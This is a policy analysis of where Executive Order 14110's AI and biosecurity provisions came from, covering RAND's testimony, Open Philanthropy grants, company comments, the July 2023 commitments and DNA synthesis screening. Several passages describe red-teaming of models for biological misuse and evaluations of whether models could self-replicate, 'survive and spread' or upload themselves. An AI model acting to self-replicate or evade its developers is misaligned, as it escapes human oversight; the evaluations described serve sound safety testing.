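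RAND did give a short public answer a year later, in September 2025. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* quotes a RAND spokesperson as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis" after policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with Cruz's claim about Matheny's admission, because the head of an organisation can acknowledge its work without having done any of it.

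### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz was referring to Alstott's recommendations. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), his written testimony of 19 September 2023, proposed six federal actions against threats from advanced AI, including its use in biological attacks. To support the claim about these recommendations in his letter, Cruz cites the testimony and the order for comparison in a footnote, but he does not match any recommendation with a clause. The table makes that comparison.

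| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters, and proposed reporting and identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Adopted in part |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them secure against theft and leaks | Used the same figure, but required companies only to report their security measures | Weakened |
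| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Required companies to report their own red-team results | Weakened; independent review and the power to hold models back omitted |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No general equivalent | Omitted |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and devices must check their customers | Put customer screening into a framework, enforced through federal research funding | Weakened; devices omitted |
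| Synthesised fragments above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, must be screened | Put sequence screening into the same framework, with no length | Weakened |

The reporting requirement for computing clusters is the closest match, but the thresholds differ. Alstott suggested more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, while the order set a default of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision then usual for training, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to meet the order's threshold. The order therefore left out H100 clusters of between 10,000 and roughly 100,000 chips, which Alstott wanted reported.

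The customer checks have another documented source. Section 4.2(c) required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The clause refers to an order Trump signed in January 2021 on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. RAND might still have suggested extending that policy to AI training, but it did not invent the idea of identifying cloud customers.

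Alstott wanted developers of models above 10^26 operations, and the people who run the hardware, to protect those models during and after training. The order used the same threshold, but on security it only required companies to tell the government how they protected their training runs and model weights, so a company with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately.

The gap between Alstott's proposals and the order is widest on independent assessment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Someone outside the company would assess the risks before training began, test the model at intervals during training, and review it again before release. If the model was not safe enough, its developer would have to wait. The order kept the testing but left it to the companies, and gave nobody the power to stop a release.

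A likely reason is the limit on what a president can order. Alstott told the senators that no part of government had clear authority over an AI that was likely to get millions of people killed, and that this authority "needs to be created". According to the hearing record, he suggested giving it to an independent agency, Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, or the Commerce Department, particularly its Bureau of Industry and Security, which later ran the order's reporting scheme. But the order's power over companies came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information. A White House lawyer might have arrived at something much like section 4.2 either by removing what needed new legislation from Alstott's list or by starting from the Act without ever seeing the list.

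A safe harbour normally protects companies from being punished for problems they disclose. Alstott wanted one so that companies and the government could tell each other about faults in their AI systems and work on solutions. The order's reports went from companies to the government, without such protection. The nearest equivalent is in section 8, which set up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI in health care but did not cover advanced AI models in general.

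The two recommendations on DNA reappear in section 4.4(b) in weaker form. Alstott wanted every provider of gene synthesis to know its customers, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote clients, and makers of benchtop synthesisers. The order concentrated on buyers of sequences already identified as risky, and mentioned neither cloud laboratories nor benchtop synthesisers, which OSTP added later. Alstott also wanted to require screening of fragments above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs (DNA letters). A short limit matters because someone could order a dangerous sequence in small pieces and join them. The order left the length for others to decide.

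The order addressed five of Alstott's six recommendations, omitted the sixth, the safe harbour, and adopted none in full. Cruz was right that the overlap is extensive but wrong that the order "captures all six". His claim also obscures that the White House did not adopt the most demanding recommendation, independent review with the power to hold a model back.

### Where the 10^26 figure came from

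The threshold of 10^26 operations is the most specific thing the order shares with RAND's public work. Matheny (2023) proposed it before Alstott did, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a House committee on 22 June. He recommended that companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, and gave more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters as examples of large. He repeated the 10^26 figure aloud at the hearing, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023).

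Matheny's June testimony, four months before the signing, is the earliest known proposal of the figure, and it resembles section 4.2 more than Alstott's list does. Matheny asked for reports on clusters, training runs and finished models, and the order required reports on all three. His testimony is therefore the place to start in tracing the origin of the reporting rules, though Cruz's letter does not cite it.

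The order's other numbers differ from RAND's, so if White House staff were working from RAND's figures, they changed all but one. Matheny's figure was 1,000 chips, Alstott gave 10,000 in his testimony, and the order's threshold was about ten times higher than Alstott's. Matheny's parameter figure was 100 billion, while the order defined a dual-use foundation model as having "at least tens of billions."

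Even the figure they kept may not have come from a common source. Neither man showed how he had arrived at it. Alstott said only that it was several times larger than any earlier AI system, and administration officials also wanted to cover only future models. The next power of ten above GPT-4's estimated training compute is 10^26, so two groups with the same aim and the same estimate could easily have chosen it independently. The number alone is therefore weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, but the unit and the type of rule also match, and together the three are good evidence.

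Politico's report of written drafts makes the connection more likely, but it does not show that RAND's drafts contained the figure or that RAND staff thought of it before anyone in the government did.

### Which came first, the testimony or the draft?

Alstott testified six weeks before Biden signed the order. Given the usual rounds of agency comment, a draft of section 4 very probably existed by then. If Alstott had been supplying text to the White House, he would have known at least part of that draft. His testimony could then have repeated proposals he had already made in private, or ideas he had first seen in the government's draft. A match between the testimony and the order would not show which of these happened.

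The differences are a little more informative. Someone who only wanted to build support for the draft would have had no obvious reason to add a safe harbour, a review of models before release and a limit of 50 base pairs. But he might have known what the order would do and asked Congress for the rest. His remarks about missing legal authority fit that explanation, although he did not mention the order in his testimony.

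Earlier testimony makes it unlikely that RAND took its ideas about computing from a late draft. In March 2023 Matheny suggested that the government treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure and consider tracking where it goes and how people use it. He gave no thresholds. By June the idea had become a proposed reporting requirement with numerical thresholds, and Alstott noted in a footnote that his testimony builds on Matheny's. RAND had been developing the proposal in public for at least seven months before the order was signed.

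That still doesn't show that the idea began at RAND. Matheny and Alstott had worked on technology policy in the White House until 2022, and Buchanan, who stayed, had argued since 2020 that computing power was the thing to watch. The three may have shared the view from the start. It is quite possible that Matheny and Alstott took the idea from the government to RAND, worked it out in more detail there, and then passed it back.

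The order also differs from Matheny's testimony in how it put pressure on companies. At the June hearing, he argued for using federal contracts, according to the record published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The government buys cloud computing services, so it could require the providers to insist on red-teaming by anyone who trained a model on their machines. He compared this to the Common Rule, which protects research participants. A university that accepts a federal research contract must make its partners follow the rule, even if they have no federal contract of their own. The order did not use this method for AI models. It did something similar for DNA through its condition on research funding, but Matheny had not proposed that.

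### RAND and the biological clauses

RAND's testimony on biology changed a good deal during 2023. In March Matheny made eight recommendations. The last, and the only one about biology, was to invest more in biosecurity and biodefence, because people might use AI to design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones. In June he made five recommendations, none about biology. In September Alstott made two recommendations on gene synthesis.

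The case for RAND's influence is therefore weaker for DNA screening than for computing. RAND did not raise screening in these testimonies until the order was nearly finished, and biosecurity specialists had been asking for it for many years. The other two witnesses at Alstott's hearing also brought it up. Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, ranked it above restricting what chatbots can tell people. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wanted research into how DNA companies could recognise a dangerous sequence that was not on any list. Alstott could have persuaded the White House to include screening, but so could many other people.

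The wording on non-experts and non-state actors is no more distinctive. The order addressed AI that lowers the barrier to biological weapons, and Alstott warned that increasingly advanced AI would reduce the barriers until a lone attacker could cause a pandemic. But the phrase was common in Washington by then. At the same hearing, Murdick talked about AI lowering "the barriers of entry" for novice criminals, in connection with arson and car theft.

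Murdick and Alstott disagreed about how much the danger had grown. Alstott wrote in his testimony that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors" with attacks that would cause pandemics. Murdick replied that the information needed to make dangerous pathogens was already very easy to get, so a chatbot that supplied it might not change much. When the chair asked about the risk, Alstott was more cautious than he had been in writing. He said that researchers were still working out how large it was, and that RAND was running an experiment in which teams with and without AI tried to plan a biological weapon. The experiment had not finished, and he would not discuss interim results.

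Alstott was thus advising Congress to act before his own organisation had measured the effect. That is defensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, and he expected the danger to increase as models improved. But the timing means RAND can't have persuaded the White House with the results of that experiment, unless officials saw them privately before it was complete.

Several of the order's biological provisions have no counterpart in any of the three testimonies. These include the separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, the National Academies study of biological data, and the review of security risks in federal datasets. Murdick came closest to proposing the review when he said that the country should improve its management of large amounts of genomic data. RAND might have suggested some of these provisions in the drafts that Politico described,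 but nothing in its public proposals shows that it did.

### The Open Philanthropy grants

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. It gave $5.5 million in April, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. It gave the other $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

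Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. He put the first into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers needed on emerging technology and security. The second also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. The foundation describes both gifts as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI and does not mention biosecurity, although DailyAI reported that the money was earmarked for AI and biosecurity.

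The April gift came after Matheny suggested tracking AI hardware in his March testimony and before he proposed the 10^26 threshold in June. It may have paid for some of the work in between. But he was already interested in monitoring computing power before the gift, as his March testimony shows, and Open Philanthropy said it gave him the money because it was impressed by his earlier work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Open Philanthropy seems to have picked someone who already shared its priorities. The October gift came too late to have paid for any of the testimony, though RAND may have been expecting it.

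The funding continued after the order with a $6 million gift to RAND's technology and security policy centre, which Alstott directed, according to Cruz's letter. The gift shows that the foundation was pleased with RAND's work, but not that the foundation had asked for any particular result.

Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but Matheny had a more direct connection with the company. In September 2023 he was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee Anthropic, while also running RAND, which advised on rules for AI companies. This was a conflict of interest, even though the rules required Anthropic to report to the government and gave it no obvious advantage.

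### Technical help or outside influence?

RAND's defenders can point out that RAND exists to advise the government, which has paid it to do so since the 1940s. In 2023, few officials understood both AI and biological weapons. Allen told the Senate hearing that the government had a "dramatic shortage" of AI talent and a significant shortage in biosecurity. Alstott had worked in both fields and knew how the White House operated. If officials asked him to draft a clause, they could change or discard it, and the comparison with his testimony suggests that they rejected much of what he wanted. Bordelon himself told Schreckinger that it was not necessarily unusual for former officials to move to a think tank that stays close to the government.

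Bordelon was more worried about the network RAND belonged to. He said Open Philanthropy funded so many think tanks that the network was becoming an echo chamber, and that people who doubted the evidence for catastrophic risk were reluctant to say so publicly. An official who consulted several of these organisations might think they had reached the same conclusion independently. RAND said the funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations. That could be true even if the money had influenced which subjects RAND studied and whom it hired.

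Critics also cite a speech Matheny gave to an effective altruism conference in 2017, when he was at IARPA. Fox News quoted him as saying there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" for effective altruists, and that they could influence the government from outside, as contractors or at think tanks. A former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since carried out this plan by placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND's spokesperson said Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that RAND did not approach AI mainly as an existential threat. The speech is evidence that he hoped to influence policy, as most people who run think tanks do. He gave it six years before Biden signed the order, and said nothing in it about what the order should contain.

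The two interpretations partly overlap, because officials who ask for technical help often get policy along with it. Someone at the White House may have asked RAND how to define a powerful AI model, and the answer, a number of operations, would have determined which companies had to report. The most useful evidence would be RAND's dated drafts and the requests that RAND says it was answering. If an official had asked for a reporting threshold, RAND supplied a detail of somebody else's policy, but if the official asked only for ideas about AI risk, the policy itself may have come from RAND.

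## What did the AI companies contribute?

AI companies gave the White House early evidence that chatbots might help people misuse biology. In July 2023, seven of them also agreed to test their models for a list of risks, and the order's reporting clause repeats that list nearly item for item. It is less clear whether the companies or government officials wrote the list.

### Gryphon's tests for Anthropic

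When Biden signed the order, RAND had not yet released the final results of its experiment on AI and attack planning, but Anthropic had already had its own findings for several months. Anthropic had approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm headed by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that his firm had worked with AI developers since February 2023 and that Anthropic was the first to ask.

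Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge someone would need to misuse biology. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so they asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Gryphon then ran a larger test on versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. Casagrande thought his team would probably have called the risk low a year earlier.

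In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, Anthropic wrote that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing a version of its model without the usual safety monitoring. The company concluded that an unprotected model could speed up misuse, an effect it called "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It also found that changing the model's training and filtering its answers reduced the danger. Anthropic did not name the experts, but Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon for the work.

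Anthropic paid for these tests and understandably kept the details secret, so outsiders had to take the findings largely on trust. Casagrande's account gives the findings some support, though his firm was working for the companies.

### The April 2023 briefing

Casagrande also briefed White House officials on how chatbots could help people make dangerous viruses, and brought a physical demonstration, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). According to the page for a related podcast, Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, the visit took place in April 2023, alarmed the officials and alerted them to the danger.

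It isn't clear who arranged the briefing. Gryphon had been testing models for about two months by then, so Casagrande was almost certainly drawing on work that Anthropic had started. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July that the company had "recently briefed a number of officials" in the government and that they found the results disquieting. Anthropic might have sent Casagrande to the White House, or officials might have invited him for his own expertise in weapons. Neither his Senate statement nor Anthropic's summary mentions the visit.

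The briefing took place three months before the companies' commitments and six months before the order, early enough to affect both. It probably helps explain why officials wanted companies to test for biological risks. But "woke them up" is a journalist's judgement made more than a year later, and Matheny had already raised the subject of AI-designed pathogens in the Senate that March.

Private briefings of this kind have continued under President Trump. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI had recently held several on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

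### What the companies asked for

Companies could also submit written proposals. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, invited comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. The following month OSTP announced, in *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that it would draw on those comments and its own consultation when it prepared a national AI strategy. Companies that commented to NTIA could therefore expect OSTP to see their views, as could many others, since NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments.

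In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), Anthropic proposed that developers register large training runs with their government before starting them. The registry would be confidential, and an entry might include the type of model, the computing power, the expected finishing date and a safety plan. Anthropic suggested 10^26 operations or more as "a plausible bar for now" for the runs that should be registered.

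Anthropic publicly proposed the figure used as the order's general threshold in a comment dated 6 June 2023, 16 days before Matheny gave it to the House committee. Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic by that September, so RAND and Anthropic may have discussed the number, or both may have taken it from someone else. But Anthropic has at least as good a claim as RAND to be its source.

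Anthropic had reservations about the computing-power measure it proposed. It argued elsewhere in the comment that regulators should look at what a model can do, because rules based mainly on computing power would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It intended the figure as a stopgap until better tests existed. The order used the figure in much the same way, as a default until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

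The company also asked for several things that would have gone further than the order:

- mandatory red-teaming by outsiders before a company could release an advanced model
- a halt to deployment when a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were insufficient
- possibly a registry to track the transfer and use of the most advanced AI chips

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, gave less detail but supported stronger regulation. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A developer might need a licence before creating such a model, and would have to assess its risks before deployment. Companies that rent out computing power might need licences too. OpenAI wrote of "significant risks to public safety" but did not mention biological weapons, although Semafor listed the company among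 the organisations that had raised that concern.

Amodei was much more direct about biology. On 25 July, four days after the companies announced their commitments, he told a Senate subcommittee that AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack within two or three years (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said current systems could supply some of the missing expertise, but "incompletely and unreliably". His forecast assumed that AI would keep improving at its recent rate and that companies would fail to add safeguards.

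He wanted Congress to require that new models pass safety tests during development and before release, with biological and other national security risks tested first. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also recommended NIST oversight of the testing, strict cybersecurity for the leading developers, and public funding for research on how to measure AI's abilities. He said Anthropic had already shared its views on cybersecurity best practice with the government.

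The order told NIST to write testing guidelines and required companies to report how they protected their models. Both provisions resemble what Anthropic wanted, but neither is distinctive to Anthropic, since NIST was the obvious agency and RAND had also called for better protection of models. None of Amodei's recommendations concerned DNA synthesis screening, which AI companies supported in a 2026 letter. If companies influenced the biological provisions, it was probably in the testing and reporting clauses.

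### The July commitments and the reporting clause

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, on subjects from watermarking to research on bias. In the first, the companies promised to red-team their models and to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) reported that independent experts would carry out part of the testing.

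The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The table shows it next to the tests that companies had to report under section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order until NIST finished its guidance. Both columns follow the original sequence.

| July commitments | Order, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lowering "barriers to entry" for weapons development, design, acquisition or use | Lowering the "barrier to entry" for non-state actors who want to develop, acquire or use biological weapons |
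| Cyber capabilities, such as helping to discover and exploit vulnerabilities | Discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits for them |
| "System interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems | Use of "software or tools to influence real or virtual events" |
| Models' capacity to copy themselves or "self-replicate" | Possibility of "self-replication or propagation" |
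| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Not included |

The first four items in the order's list match the July commitments in content and sequence. Many warnings that year mentioned biology and hacking together, so those two matches are weak evidence that the drafters used the commitments. Self-replication was a more specialised worry, so its match is stronger evidence. The third item is the strongest, because the order's phrase about using tools "to influence real or virtual events" is obscure on its own and could describe almost any software. It makes sense as a lawyer's rewording of the commitments, which covered the risk of models operating other programs or machines. Whoever drafted the clause very probably had the July list, or an earlier version of it, to hand.

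The drafters also removed the references to chemical and radiological weapons and to bias, which the order addresses at length in other sections. They added "non-state actors", a phrase that is not in the commitments. Someone in government, or advising it, evidently wanted the clause to focus on terrorists and lone attackers.

Other parts of the order resemble the companies' commitments less closely. The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders, and the order required them to report how they protected weights. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the order's general threshold was also meant for future models.

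Officials had always presented the commitments as a stage on the way to regulation. The July document calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined on 12 September at a White House meeting convened by officials including Raimondo and Zients, who both worked on the order. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action". It would have been natural for the order to reuse language that 15 companies had already accepted.

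### Who wrote the list?

The commitments are a likely source for the clause. The White House published them and the companies signed them, presumably after the two sides exchanged drafts, but the published text doesn't show who proposed the four risks.

There is some evidence that the companies contributed, most of it about Anthropic. The company wrote in its July summary that it was "pleased to advocate for and join" the commitments, so it had lobbied for them in some form. It had also been working on self-replication before most officials were thinking about it. Since November 2022 it had been helping the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, check whether its model could "survive and spread" without human help. In its June comment to NTIA, six weeks before the announcement, it suggested testing whether models could upload themselves to the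 internet and earn money, design weapons, or launch cyberattacks. Those examples cover three of the four risks, though in a different order and without singling out biology.

OpenAI's comment of 12 June may also be a clue. In it, OpenAI saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies on subjects including "pre-deployment testing" and "content provenance" (ways to show where an image or recording came from). Both became commitments in July. The company may already have been discussing them with the White House, or it may have been offering what it was willing to do.

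The case for the officials rests on their earlier interest in the subject. By June they had heard Casagrande's briefing, which gave them their own reason to put biology at the top of a list. Biden had also told AI executives in May that companies were responsible for the safety of their products. In *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale considered the red-teaming commitment consistent with that message. But a general demand for safety doesn't explain why the commitment includes an item on self-replication.

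People outside the companies and the government also had these ideas. *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, warned that future models might manipulate people, discover cyber vulnerabilities or develop new biological weapons. Anthropic's comment linked to work by Google DeepMind on tests for dangerous abilities. People at the companies, the research groups and the White House were reading much of the same material in 2023, and any of them could have produced a similar list.

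My best reading of this evidence would be that company staff supplied the more technical items.

The AI companies had done the testing on self-replication and tool use, while officials had their own reasons to care about terrorism and hacking. Whoever wrote the first version, the companies had agreed to these tests before the order required them to report the results, so they had little ground to object.

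### What the companies did not get

The order left out the strongest measures that the companies had requested. It did not include the licensing that OpenAI wanted or the compulsory outside testing that Anthropic wanted, and it did not require models to pass a test before release. The companies disagreed about how far to go. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing in June 2023, although the tests that Amodei requested a month later would have worked rather like a licence, since a model that failed could not go on sale.

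The order had legal force, which the July commitments lacked, but it was also narrower in some respects. The companies had promised to use outside experts and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. Section 4.2 required them to report to the government, not the public, and the interim clause covered only the tests they had chosen to run.

This suited some of the companies' stated preferences. In its comment, Anthropic had warned that broad disclosure could expose trade secrets and help hostile states, and asked the government to require only the minimum information it needed. OpenAI had wanted any registration scheme to keep the information secure. But the order also required reports on who owned the model weights and where large computing clusters were located, both commercially sensitive details.

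### Openly released models

A company that runs its model on its own computers can filter the answers and ban users. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. The biological threat was therefore a particularly strong argument against open release. Amodei told the senators that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if these became powerful enough, and Anthropic made a similar point in its July summary about small models adapted from open ones. Anthropic sold access to a closed model, so the argument also favoured its own business.

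People who favoured open models replied that the evidence was poor. Semafor reported that an anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, checked the citations in one policy paper on AI and bioterrorism and found them unconvincing. A number of AI researchers shared the post. Semafor also compared the dispute to the 1990s debate over bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually banned sharing such instructions in narrow circumstances, apparently with little effect.

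The order called for a public consultation on open release of model weights and a report to the president, rather than banning the practice. NTIA, which ran the consultation, asked about the benefits of widely available weights as well as the risks, and took comments until 27 March 2024. The July commitments had not restricted open release either. They protected only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, could sign without changing its policy.

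### Did the threat help the largest companies?

Some critics believe the leading AI companies promoted frightening scenarios to burden their competitors. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future rivals, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In July 2026, a security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) called Anthropic's warnings a hype machine for cornering the market, though that complaint was about hacking, not biology.

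OpenAI's request for licences gives the accusation some support. Licensing tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers and safety teams, and OpenAI already had both. But OpenAI also asked the government to define the rules carefully so that everyone could "fairly compete and innovate", and it wanted licences only for models more capable than those already shown to be safe. OpenAI would itself have needed a licence for these more capable models, as would a new company trying to overtake it.

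The accusation describes the order itself much less well. Section 4.2 required reports, mainly from the companies with the largest models. The Commerce Department expected the thresholds to cover very few companies, and the burden Buchanan described was too small to keep a serious competitor out of the market. In section 2(b), Biden also told agencies to address the risk that dominant firms would use their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors, which a company trying to use the order to protect its position is unlikely to have wanted.

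Officials would have needed a new law to turn the reports into a licensing scheme, and the order lasted less than 15 months. A critic could still argue that reporting was a first step towards such a scheme, since OpenAI itself had written that disclosure would help policymakers "design effective regulatory solutions". Only the separate threshold for biological models was low enough to affect small developers and universities. Anthropic's proposed registry had a single threshold for all models, and a burden on university biologists would have done little to help a company that sells chatbots.

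### How good was the evidence in 2023?

CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) described the companies' warnings as rising from the heads of the leading AI laboratories to Vice President Kamala Harris, who discussed AI-made bioweapons in a speech two days after the order was signed. Several biosecurity specialists thought the evidence did not yet justify this much alarm.

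Their main objection was that information is only part of the problem. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, told Semafor that biological work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working in a laboratory. She doubted that a chatbot could replace it. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said even experts can't reliably predict how a pathogen will behave in a human population. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought that a tool tuned for biology might be more dangerous than a general chatbot, but that the physical work would still be very hard.

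Gryphon's tests could not answer this objection, because they showed that a model knew things, but not that it would help an attacker more than a search engine or a library would. Casagrande conceded in December 2023 that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison. The RAND experiment, in which Gryphon took part, attempted one. He said its preliminary results showed that teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack better than teams with only the internet, but did no better on the science. The final results showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

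Officials were therefore acting on a forecast. Casagrande and Amodei both expected the next few generations of models to be much more capable, and a reporting rule was a fairly easy way to find out whether they were right. By 2026 the evidence was stronger but still incomplete. People using Anthropic's 2025 models had written much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet, but a laboratory trial with just eight participants had found no benefit. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reported growing concern among experts who still saw many barriers to making a weapon.

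## Who brought DNA synthesis screening into an order on AI?

No public record names the official who put DNA synthesis screening into Order 14110. The idea of screening was at least 16 years older than the order, and its first supporters were not thinking about AI. During 2023 several groups linked screening to chatbots and biological design tools, and officials had many chances to hear from them. But the order's screening clause more closely resembles the government's own guidance and a Senate bill than any one of the AI proposals.

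### Screening before the AI debate

In 2006, journalists from the British newspaper The Guardian ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a home address. Williams and Kane (2023) write in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* that the controversy may have helped push governments and companies to act. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the paper in February 2023.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, took up the problem at about the same time. Its report recommended, among other things, that the government develop screening tools for DNA companies and their customers. CSET attributes a stronger position to the board, listing it among the experts who had long recommended mandatory checks on both sequences and buyers.

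In 2009, before the government acted, a group of DNA synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members must follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers. People in the field often say that companies screen 80 per cent of all orders. Williams and Kane found no hard evidence for the figure but thought it reasonable, because the ten largest companies belonged to the consortium.

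In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued voluntary guidance for DNA synthesis companies. It advised them to verify every customer's identity, check the name against government blacklists, and look for warning signs such as a private delivery address or an unusual payment method. It also advised them to compare each order for double-stranded DNA with known sequences. If the closest match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the company should find out what the buyer wanted the DNA for, and could ask the FBI for help.

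Following this advice cost money, and as the price of DNA fell, screening took up a growing share of a company's costs. GeneWiz, a large provider, had resisted joining the consortium because its profit margins were too small to pay for it. Companies that did screen were at a disadvantage and have long asked for rules that would also bind their competitors, according to ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group.

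HHS began revising the guidance in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. It published a draft in April 2022 and the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the order. HHS said it revised the guidance mainly because biotechnology had changed. Laboratories could now build long sequences from very short pieces, and many had bought benchtop synthesisers.

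As ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acids* explains, the 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA from agents that the government already regulated. The 2023 version extended this to all DNA and RNA, and to any sequence known to make an organism or toxin more harmful, as soon as companies could practically check for it. It also advised makers of benchtop machines to verify their customers and build sequence checks into the equipment.

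HHS's draft had recommended screening pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (single DNA or RNA letters), but the final text kept the old minimum of 200 and gave companies three years to reach 50. The limit of 50 had been in a government draft for more than a year when Alstott suggested it to the Senate in September 2023, so RAND did not originate it.

By mid-October 2023, the government had an up-to-date screening standard but still had no way to make anyone follow it.

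### Two bills in Congress

On 19 July 2023, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023). The bill would have required HHS to write a regulation making DNA companies and makers of synthesis equipment screen, and to verify that they complied. Federal agencies and anyone who received federal funds would have had to buy from verified suppliers, and researchers who broke this rule could have lost their grants.

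John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd, senators from different parties, proposed a milder bill. The *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (Hickenlooper and Budd, 2023), as they described it that month, would have required HHS to update its 2010 guidance, build a database of dangerous sequences with suggestions from the public, study the industry, and give technical help to companies that asked for it. It would not have required any company to screen. HHS updated the guidance three months later without the bill.

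Neither Markey's bill nor the two senators' summary of their own bill mentions AI, so screening evidently had some support in Congress that didn't depend on concern about AI. But at least one member had already linked AI to biosecurity. In October 2022, Anna Eshoo, Markey's House partner on his bill, urged the national security adviser and OSTP to address biosecurity risks from AI.

### Who first suggested using research money?

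The condition on federal funding was the only part of section 4.4(b) that would have changed what researchers could buy. Williams and Kane trace that idea to the federal biosecurity board, which they say suggested it in 2006, although they date the board's report to 2007. Either date is well before 2023, so none of the groups that wrote about AI that year invented the idea.

Others had revived the idea several times since. Both houses of California's legislature passed a bill requiring the state's health department to verify that DNA synthesis companies screened, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, reportedly because he feared that federal law would override it. In 2022 the state told its university system to write guidance on buying synthetic DNA from companies that guard against misuse.

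In their February 2023 report, Williams and Kane treated the funding condition as a second choice. They wanted a law requiring every provider to screen its customers and orders. If that met "considerable opposition", they thought the government should instead require federally funded research to use DNA only from companies that screened. They admitted this would probably not make screening universal, but thought it would establish a norm and prepare the way for wider rules.

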